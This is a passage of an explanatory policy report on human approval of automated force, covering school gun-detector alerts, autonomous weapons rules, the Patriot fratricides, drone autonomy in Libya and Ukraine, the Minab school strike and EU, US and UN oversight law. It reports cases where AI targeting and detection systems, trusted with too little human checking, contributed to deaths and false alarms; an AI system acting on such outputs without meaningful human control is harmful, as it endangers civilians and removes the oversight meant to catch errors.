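Suppose the check catches 90 percent of false alarms and the delay loses half the benefit of acting. For doors, C1 is 0.2 and L is about 50, so the school should lock first and check afterwards whenever the probability of a real gun exceeds about 0.4 percent. For armed officers, C1 is 100 and L is 150, half of the 300 units in the earlier example, so the check should come first unless the probability exceeds 37.5 percent. Several callers reporting gunshots would raise the probability well above that, and waiting for a reviewer would then be wrong. Fewer than 1 percent of the camera alerts that Omnilert's staff forward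 needed the police, so a single alert of that kind falls far below the threshold.

The numbers are invented, and a larger L would lower both thresholds. But officials can usually check an alert while the police are driving to the scene. At Kenwood the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report, and the officials had needed only two minutes to review the alert. If someone had called the police as soon as the alert came in at 7:04, and the response had taken the same six minutes, the first car would have arrived at about 7:10, four minutes after the cancellation. The review would not have delayed the police, provided that somebody could reach the cars to call them off. Racing to a call carries its own risk of a crash, but unlike a shot, it can be stopped by radio.

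Locking first also becomes less effective when false alarms are frequent. The students' lawyer counts 12 false positives a day. If each one locked a school, each of the district's 165 schools would lock about once every two weeks, and staff would learn to take lockdowns less seriously, as they did in Uvalde. On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after Kenwood, another Omnilert alert led police to search Parkville High School in the same county while students waited in a supervised area, according to the AI Incident Database. The police found no weapon. Frequent false alarms are a further reason to lock doors quietly and announce nothing until a person has confirmed the alert.

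## Autonomous weapons and proposals for human control

Because a strike cannot be undone, proposals to keep people in control of weapons focus on who chooses the target and what that person must know beforehand.

### How an engagement runs

An army hunting two rocket launchers mounted on lorries in a valley might send a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that can circle for an hour while it searches for a target. The attack would then have five steps.

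1. Detect. The drone's infrared camera picks out a warm vehicle on a road.
2. Identify. Software compares the vehicle with stored examples and gives it a score of 90 percent as a launcher.
3. Track. The camera stays on the lorry as it moves, so that the drone can follow it.
4. Decide. A person or the software settles whether to attack. The laws of war allow attacks only on military targets, forbid attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain, and require precautions such as waiting for a bus to pass.
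5. Fire. The drone dives into the lorry and explodes.

Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. Machines have detected and tracked targets for decades. The decision to attack is harder to hand over to them because it means weighing civilian lives against a military gain, and no sensor can measure that balance.

The Pentagon's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target.

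- With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator picks out the lorry on her screen. The drone may do everything else, including steering itself in the final dive.
- With an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, the drone picks the lorry and attacks unless the operator steps in. The design must let her stop the attack before it does unacceptable damage.
- With any other autonomous weapon, a commander sends the drone to the valley and it attacks a vehicle that matches its target description. Nobody has to see the lorry first.

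If the drone selects its own targets, the risk depends heavily on where it searches. Suppose its software recognises 95 percent of launchers and mistakes one ordinary lorry in 100 for a launcher. If the valley contains the two launchers and 300 other lorries, the software will on average match 1.9 launchers and 3 harmless lorries, so only 39 percent of its matches are launchers. If the two launchers are instead on a closed desert road with five other lorries, 97 percent of its matches are launchers. These invented numbers illustrate why many proposals limit the area and duration of a search.

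The directive's categories are not always clear-cut. Semi-autonomous weapons include homing missiles that find their target after launch, if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target is in view. An operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general type of tank. Just Security raises the case of a formation that scatters in the 20 minutes before a drone swarm arrives. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one.

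Weapons that select their own targets are not new. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and attack enemy radars since the early 1990s, which arguably makes it autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar and software detect, identify and track objects in the sky, and in automatic mode it can also launch missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

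On 23 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado jet that was returning to base. The British inquiry found that the software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria for such missiles were so broad that a descending jet met them. The battery received no valid identification signal from the aircraft, and its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not easily check with other units. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired in what they thought was self-defence.

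On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 that the software had identified as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer told the crew to ready the launchers, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode. The launch itself was automatic, but people had chosen the mode and readied the launchers.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while some 60 Patriot units were in the field. The software therefore had millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate was likely to kill someone.

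### Kargu-2 drones in Libya

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, had hunted down the troops and supply convoys of the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from government forces in Libya a year earlier. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. News outlets around the world reported that a robot might have killed people on its own for the first time.

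The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the Kargu-2's precision strikes. The panel established that the drones were in Libya, but it did not identify anyone they had killed and published no evidence that a drone had selected a target by itself. It remains unknown whether a person or a machine made the final decision in any strike. The wreckage cannot resolve the question, because the same drone could have flown under human control or autonomously.

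### Drones in Ukraine that steer themselves

Radio jamming has pushed both sides in Ukraine towards autonomy. A pilot often loses the video link to a small attack drone just before impact, because the enemy jams signals near the target and hills or buildings block them when the drone flies low. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone's computer tracks the vehicle and steers into it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that such autonomous navigation raised the hit rate from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent.

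A person still selects the target, so the Pentagon would call these drones semi-autonomous. But if a drone travelling at 100 kilometres an hour loses its link 500 metres from a tank, it flies alone for 18 seconds, and the pilot cannot call off the attack if an ambulance pulls up beside the tank. An artillery shell can be beyond recall for longer than that and is not considered autonomous, but it lands roughly where the gunners aimed it. The drone's software could lose the tank in smoke and lock on to the ambulance.

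Other drones can do more by themselves. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, operators still selected the final targets, but the drones could adjust their course after losing the signal and use onboard computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, can search for, choose and attack targets without an operator, though this claim comes from the side the drone attacks.

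### The school in Minab

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon announced an investigation. The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

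Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The military was using Maven, a targeting system from the American company Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because if a database still listed the school as part of the base, the software could have passed the error on while working as designed, much as Flock's cameras did with the faulty hotlist entry in Minnesota.

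A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV, that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. By that account, a person took the final step in Minab. The question of human control also arose over Gaza in 2024, when +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Israeli personnel approved targets from an AI system called Lavender after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military disputes this, calling the figures baseless and describing Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

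If the press reports are right, requiring a person to approve each strike would not have saved the school, because the person who approved the strike relied on wrong information. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it is doubtful whether it covers software that only recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the Pentagon should treat the targeting software as a weapon system in its own right.

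### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to make sure that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use of force. It does not require a person in the loop, though officials often think it does. In 2021 an American colonel responsible for defence against drones said that existing policy required a person to authorise each engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says of the colonel, "He is simply wrong". In June 2026 a Pentagon official made the same mistake, telling the news site NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the directive maintains that an operator has always been in the loop.

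*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that judgment means people deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not controlling it manually. In the valley, a commander who knows that the road is closed to civilians could limit the search to one hour and send an autonomous drone. The attack could meet the standard even if nobody sees the lorry before the drone strikes it.

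The directive relies more on checks before anyone uses the weapon. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. They have to verify, among other things, that:

- the weapon stays within the area and time that the commander intended, and stops or asks an operator if it cannot;
- testing covers realistic conditions, including enemy interference;
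- lawyers have reviewed the weapon's legality.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The directive aims to reduce unintended attacks to acceptable levels, not to the lowest level possible.

American diplomats said in 2016 that the standard is deliberately flexible because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation. A ship's crew under missile attack cannot deliberate for as long as a team that has followed a lorry for a day. But the standard does not make clear how little judgment is too little. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

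In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. The new text anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that fast future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, warned that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text had become public by early December.

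### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has urged governments since 2021 to adopt two bans and a set of limits on autonomous weapons.

The first ban covers autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently predict. The army hunting the launchers would have to know how its drone behaves in the valley's weather and traffic. A drone tested only in the desert might fall under the ban, as might one that kept learning during flight. Predictability is a matter of degree, and the proposal does not specify how reliable the predictions must be.

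The second ban covers autonomous weapons that target people. A rocket launcher is a military target by its nature, but a soldier stops being a lawful target when he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and software would have to recognise that moment. Under this ban, the drone in the valley could attack the launcher but not crew members running away. The ban does not protect the crew inside the launcher, and critics ask why a machine may kill them there but not on foot. The practical answer is that recognising a launcher is easier than judging a person's intentions.

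Directive 3000.09 makes a similar distinction but does not impose a ban. Its exemption for supervised defensive weapons does not cover a gun that selects human attackers as targets.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes limits on the types of target, on the area, duration and scale of an attack, and on where armies may use them, for example only in places without civilians. People would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to step in and switch it off. The closed desert road could meet these conditions, but the busy valley could not, even if the army urgently needed to destroy the launchers.

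### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" from 2013. Supporters of this standard broadly agree that people must understand what will trigger the weapon, limit where and when it can attack, and be able to stop it. In September 2025, 42 states called for the standard in a joint statement, according to The Cove. The British defence ministry also uses the phrase but says that "context-appropriate human involvement" can achieve such control, which is close to the American position.

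In the valley, the standard would require the commander who decides to launch to know that the software mistakes one lorry in 100 for a launcher and roughly how many lorries are on the road. She would also need a working link to the drone. If the enemy jammed the link, the drone would have to turn back or crash somewhere empty.

Military planners object that this would give the enemy an easy defence. A weaker version would let the drone complete an attack on a target a person had already selected, but not look for a new one. Ukraine's terminal guidance could comply with that version, but Russia's V2U could not if it works as Ukrainian intelligence says.

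Human control can also be a formality. An article in The Cove describes a hypothetical Australian officer who receives a strike recommendation from an ally's AI at 2:47 a.m. with a confidence score of 0.94. She has 90 seconds to approve it, and her legal adviser has 30. She is in the loop, but she did not build the tool and cannot fully audit it. The article proposes that the adviser ask five set questions, starting with whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. If outdated intelligence led to the Minab strike, a recent picture of the building might have answered that question.

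### What an outsider could check

A requirement for human judgment is harder to verify than a limit on missile silos, because an inspector can count silos but would have to establish what a person knew and had time to consider. The table shows how each standard applies to the drone in the valley.

| Standard | What it requires there | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgment | A commander weighs the risk before launch | Whether the written policy exists; approvals and waivers only if the government discloses them |
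| Red Cross ban on unpredictable weapons | Tests in similar terrain, weather and traffic | Test results, if the owner shares them |
| Red Cross ban on targeting people | The drone attacks the launcher, not people on foot | Target types in the software, if inspectors get access; the pattern of victims after repeated strikes |
| Red Cross limits on other weapons | A small area, a short search, few or no civilians | Place and surroundings of the strike; not whether anyone supervised it |
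| Meaningful human control | An informed operator who can stop the drone | Records of what she saw, when she acted and whether the link worked |

The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is probably the easiest proposal to check from outside, because it depends on what the weapon attacks and not on anyone's state of mind. But a software update could add people to the target list overnight, and video of a drone killing a soldier on foot would not show whether a pilot had chosen him. For example, the panel of experts and the manufacturer still disagree about how the Kargu-2 worked in Libya.

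Reliable records would make it easier to check compliance with any standard of human control. A drone could store the image it matched, the match score, the operator's commands and the state of the communications link. Foreign inspectors would rarely see these records, because they reveal how to deceive the weapon, but a military prosecutor or a parliamentary committee could review them.

In the United States, the Pentagon must tell Congress much more about autonomous weapons than the public learns. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it must brief Congress on any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and give notice of each waiver with its reasons. Before the directive's 2023 update, no part of the Pentagon had triggered the full review, a department official confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon's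 autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons were going through the review after the update. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the review takes place or whether it stops bad weapons.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon projects that use AI, for example to identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Only three of the ten authorised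 posts in the Pentagon's responsible AI division were filled. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage.

A rule can be useful even when verification is weak. A 1995 treaty protocol bans blinding laser weapons without providing for inspections, and armies have not fielded them on any scale. Autonomy differs because it can be a software setting in a drone that an army already owns, while a blinding laser is a separate product that armies can do without.

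### The negotiations in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and incendiaries. In September 2026 the treaty's group of governmental experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument but did not settle whether the instrument should be binding. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, urged governments to spend one year turning those elements into a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others.

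The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva early on 21 November with a mandate for experts to spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. They will then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

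The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Both have long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The United States also argues, as it did in a 2018 paper to the expert group, that autonomy can make attacks more accurate and spare civilians.

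Supporters of a treaty agree that existing law applies, but say it does not specify how much a person must know about a target that a machine will choose later. The ICRC argues that an army cannot comply with the law if it cannot predict and limit what its weapon will hit. The American point about accuracy is a good reason not to ban all autonomy, but it is not an objection to the ICRC's plan, which would still allow an accurate anti-radar drone over an empty desert.

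In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, and Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 that spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference. But the convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Supporters could move the talks to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Governments took a similar route in 1997, when they agreed a ban on landmines outside the convention after talks within it had fallen short. The United States and Russia never joined that ban. A treaty without the leading military powers may still set a norm, but it would not bind the armies most likely to field these weapons first.

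### The autonomy clauses in the American defence bill

Congress could write human oversight of the use of force into American law before the talks in Geneva produce an international agreement. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence policy bill for fiscal 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), has a section on the subject.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". As part of that responsibility, operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the Pentagon must keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The bill would also make the senior review a legal requirement, create a database of failures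 and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

The record-keeping rule matters most for outside checks because it would give auditors something to examine. The other duties may be weaker than they sound. A bill that the committee drew on, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), requires designs to allow supervision and intervention only "to the maximum extent practicable" and when appropriate for the system. A drone built to fly without a radio link could satisfy that wording. Liang also notes that the administration wants to cut by two-thirds the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to check these weapons.

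The House version tells the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous systems and consider many of the same issues, but it leaves more of the detail to the department.

Neither version is law. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate has not taken up its own since an attempt to begin debate failed by 50 votes to 46 on 14 July, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In mid-November committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass one before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and a Congress with Democratic majorities will start again.

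The Pentagon plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command would bring the armed forces' drone programmes together.

### Limits set by AI companies

Some AI companies' contracts restrict the use of their models in weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he did not reject such weapons in principle.

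The government ended Anthropic's federal contract on 27 February. A federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction in the dispute on 26 March, and on 8 April an appeals court in Washington denied the company's request for an emergency stay, according to The Cove.

Defenders of company limits argue that the engineers who build a model are well placed to judge where it fails. An "any lawful use" clause offers little protection if the law does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's supporters reply that elected officials should decide how the country fights, and that a supplier able to withdraw its software in wartime puts soldiers at risk. The argument about withdrawal is weaker against a limit both sides agree on in advance than against one a company imposes in the middle of an operation.

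The presidential memorandum of 5 June sided with the government. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it requires contracts that bar vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval. The memorandum also directs agencies to drop companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

Company limits can also change quickly or restrict little. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. It said its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. The department's Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, not human control, so that clause may rule out very little.

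## Human approval rules for non-lethal force and confinement

Product safety law, data protection law, aviation law and police standards govern devices such as a school's locks or a lender's starter interrupter, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover. Different bodies wrote these rules for different purposes, but they can be compared by asking who must approve an act, when, with what information, and what happens if nobody does.

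### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. One of them is human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision as amended in July 2026. The company that supplies the system must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
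- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system, with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Nothing on this list requires anyone to approve an act beforehand. A lockdown system that acted by itself could comply if a trained person watched it and could stop it. That person would be "on the loop", and the doors would lock unless they stepped in. Oversight has to match the risk, so a regulator could require prior approval for a very harmful act, but Article 14 does not specify any such act.

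The duty on automation bias is light, because a reviewer can know about the bias and still follow the machine. If an operator presses the stop button halfway through a lockdown, the "safe state" could mean locked doors or open ones, and the article leaves the choice to the designer.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya allows both to work for the same organisation and one to be the system's operator. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the second check for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. This exception could remove the safeguard where it matters most, because the police are the most likely to arrest somebody over a false match.

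Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned most live biometric identification by police in public places (The National Law Review, *EU AI Act Readiness*). Article 5 allows exceptions, such as searching for an abducted child, but a judge or independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In an emergency the police may start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the request is refused, they must stop and delete the results. The article also forbids basing a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person solely on the system's output. These are the clearest approval rules in the Act, though they apply to recognising people, not guns or number plates.

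### Which safety systems count as high-risk

An annex to the Act lists the high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, explains how the Commission interprets that list. Classification depends on the purpose the supplier intends for the system. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list, so a supplier cannot avoid the duties just by promising that a person will confirm each alert.

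The police part of the annex has five entries:

- assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime;
- lie detectors and similar tools;
- evaluating the reliability of evidence;
- assessing a person's risk of offending;
- profiling people during an investigation.

The Commission places plate readers, weapon detection and gunshot detection outside all five. It also excludes software that looks for suspicious movements, including a posture that could mean someone is holding a weapon. It argues that these systems examine vehicles, objects, sounds or behaviour and do not identify or profile a person. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a companion web page, similarly treats software on a drone or robot that looks for armed people at a crime scene, unless the software also has biometric functions.

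This describes the software accurately but leaves out the police response. A gun detector examines an object, and the police then point their weapons at whoever is holding it. The Commission's note on plate readers warns about surveillance and privacy, but not about drivers stopped at gunpoint because of a false match.

A gun detector can still be high-risk under a separate entry for emergency services, which covers systems that dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances, or decide who gets help first. The European Commission counts an alert system only if its supplier specifically intends it to decide when or where to send responders. One example is wildfire software that sends crews automatically or clearly recommends where to put them. That software is high-risk even though staff still make the decisions, while software that only forecasts fires is not.

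An alert that goes straight into a dispatcher's queue with a request for officers resembles the software that sends fire crews, while one that goes to a school security desk, where somebody decides whether to phone the police, is closer to a forecast. Many products fall between the two, and the vendor's description may determine how they are classified. Vendors cannot avoid the rules merely by selling the detector and the dispatching software as separate modules, because the Commission assesses the modules as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person.

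The rest of the annex adds little. Its education entries cover admissions, grades, placement and cheating in tests, not weapons. Its infrastructure entries cover road traffic and utilities such as water and electricity, but not school buildings. Software that scores a borrower's creditworthiness is high-risk, but a starter interrupter that reacts to a missed payment does no such scoring. The Act leaves most of the regulation of cars and aircraft to separate safety laws.

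Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If an army lends the police a surveillance drone for a protest, the use is no longer exclusively military, and the Act can apply.

None of the high-risk duties is in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. Only one of these standards, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

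Systems already on the market come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A state school that installed a police-dispatching gun detector in 2026 could therefore use it for four years before Article 14 applied. A system made only for private schools might never have to comply if its design stayed the same.

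### Decisions made solely by machine

European data protection law deals more directly with human approval. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. A recital adds that such decisions should not concern children.

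A human therefore usually reviews the decision afterwards, and only if somebody asks. A European lender that disabled cars automatically would probably argue that its contract made this necessary, and the borrower could then demand a human review. The review would be useful only if the employee had the power to restart the car, since at USASF an employee's promise was often not enough.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but European data protection authorities do not accept a token human role as a way around it. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on the score in deciding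 whether to lend. If courts applied that reasoning to threat scores, Article 22 would still cover decisions at a monitoring centre that approved nearly everything the software flagged.

A separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, covers the police. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides at least a right to human intervention. Neither consent nor a contract can justify such a decision on its own. In effect, legislators approve a type of automated decision in advance and the person affected can ask for human intervention afterwards, but nobody has to approve each decision before it takes effect.

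### American rules on armed drones and robots

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Its rules instead tend to ban or license particular equipment. Section 363 of a 2018 aviation law makes it illegal to fly a drone carrying a dangerous weapon without specific authorisation from the head of the Federal Aviation Administration. The FAA's public notice *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) puts the maximum penalty at $25,000 per violation and defines a dangerous weapon as anything used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious bodily injury.

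A federal official must authorise the operator before the drone may fly armed, but the section does not require anyone to approve each use of the weapon after that. Whether the section covers a Taser or pepper gel is also debatable, because manufacturers design them to subdue people without serious injury. The FAA regulates airspace, so its rules generally do not apply to drones that stay inside a school building. The agency's ban is therefore a weak check on a system like Campus Guardian Angel.

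State laws differ on whether police drones may carry less-lethal weapons. In an article about a 2015 North Dakota law, the American Civil Liberties Union listed Oregon, Virginia and Wisconsin among the states with flat bans on armed drones. North Dakota banned only "lethal weapons" on police drones, which left Tasers and pepper spray legal. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *North Dakota becomes first state to legalize weaponized police drones*, the same law required police to get a judge's warrant before using a drone for surveillance. It had no such requirement for using a Taser from a drone.

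The bill's sponsor, Rick Becker, did not want this gap. He knew of no police agency that planned to arm its drones, and said he would propose a complete ban in 2017. The North Dakota Legislature's *2019 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2019) show him still discussing how to close the gap, including by striking the word "lethal".

Ground robots have attracted less legislation. California requires a city council or other governing body to approve a written policy before police acquire or use certain equipment, including remotely piloted vehicles, and to review the policy every year. San Francisco's supervisors voted on robots and deadly force because of this requirement. The supervisors approve the policy, but police commanders still make the decision in an emergency. A Massachusetts bill introduced in 2023 would have banned the sale and use of robots and drones with mounted weapons, with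 exceptions for the military and bomb disposal.

### Laws that put detectors in schools

State lawmakers have focused more on getting detectors into schools than on regulating what happens after an alert. In March 2026, Blad reported on bills in Georgia, South Carolina and Rhode Island that would require weapons detection at the entrances of all public schools. Georgia's bill, which would also accept ordinary metal detectors or hand-held wands, had passed the state House. The other two had not reached a full vote. A Tennessee bill offered districts grants to try the technology.

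As Blad describes them, none of the four would require a person to verify an alert before doors lock or police set out. This may matter little for walk-through scanners, because staff at the entrance can open the bag. It matters more for camera software, which may alert the police before anybody at the school has seen the student.

A school district that must own a detector but cannot afford people to watch it has a reason to let the software act alone. Georgia lawmakers said districts could pay for detectors from existing safety grants, but an assistant superintendent in Cobb County, which has 109 schools, said many districts had already committed that money to school police. The consultant Ken Trump points out that states may help with the purchase but overlook the cost of staff, software contracts and maintenance.

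Chuck Efstration, the Georgia bill's sponsor, argued that nobody would leave a courthouse unguarded just because other risks remain. But courthouses usually have guards at the door to deal with each alarm, so a mandate modelled on courthouses would have to pay for guards too.

### United Nations standards for police

The UN's main standards on police use of force are a code of conduct from 1979 and the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms from 1990. The UN's *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020) applies them to weapons such as Tasers, tear gas and pepper spray. None of the three is a treaty, but they draw on treaties that protect life and liberty.

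The United Nations (2019), in the advance text of its guidance, required police to try non-violent means first as far as possible, and to use force only when strictly necessary and in proportion to the threat. It also asked them to delay contact with a person if waiting would make violence less likely and endanger nobody. An officer responding to an unconfirmed camera alert would have good reason to watch from a distance first.

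These rules assume that an official at the scene judges whether force is necessary, and some fit remote force awkwardly. Officers should be identifiable, for instance by a nametag or service number, but a person sprayed by a drone cannot see who is flying it. Under the guidance, police should also mark their weapons, which could identify the drone but not the pilot. Other rules carry over easily. A private company that does police work must promptly report any death or injury its weapons cause, and this would apply even if its pilots worked remotely from another state.

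The guidance avoids the word "non-lethal" because any weapon can kill. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, had asked the Human Rights Council in 2014 to set out a legal framework for armed drones. Later that year he warned the General Assembly that police might rely on the label "less lethal" and fail to check whether the force was excessive. According to Common Dreams (2014), he also asked whether remote-controlled weapons should be accepted as readily in policing as in war, and who is responsible "if things go wrong".

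The UN's Human Rights Committee has been more direct about fully automated force. In 2018 it wrote that states should not put autonomous weapons into operation, in war or in peace, unless their use respects the right to life. In 2020 it added that police at public gatherings must never use weapons that can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention. Both statements concern killing, but a machine that fired pepper gel by itself would still have to meet the ordinary tests of necessity and proportionality, and it is hard to see how software could show that it had tried talking first.

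### One lockdown under each rule

Suppose the school in the tripod example has switched off human review. The software gives the tripod a score of 87 percent. Three seconds later, before anyone has looked at the image, it has locked every outer and classroom door on the campus against people in the corridors and sent the student's picture to the police computer with a request for officers. The table shows how each rule treats the lockdown and the police request, assuming that the rule applies where the school is and that the AI Act's high-risk duties are in force.

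| Rule | Locking the doors | Requesting police over the student |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Does not apply if the system only locks doors | Permits it if a trained person can monitor and stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably does not apply, because the decision is about a building | Forbids it unless an exception applies, if the request counts as a decision about the student |
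| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Does not apply to a school | Forbids the police to act on the score alone without an authorising law, if this significantly affects the student |
| American bans on armed drones | Do not apply | Do not apply |
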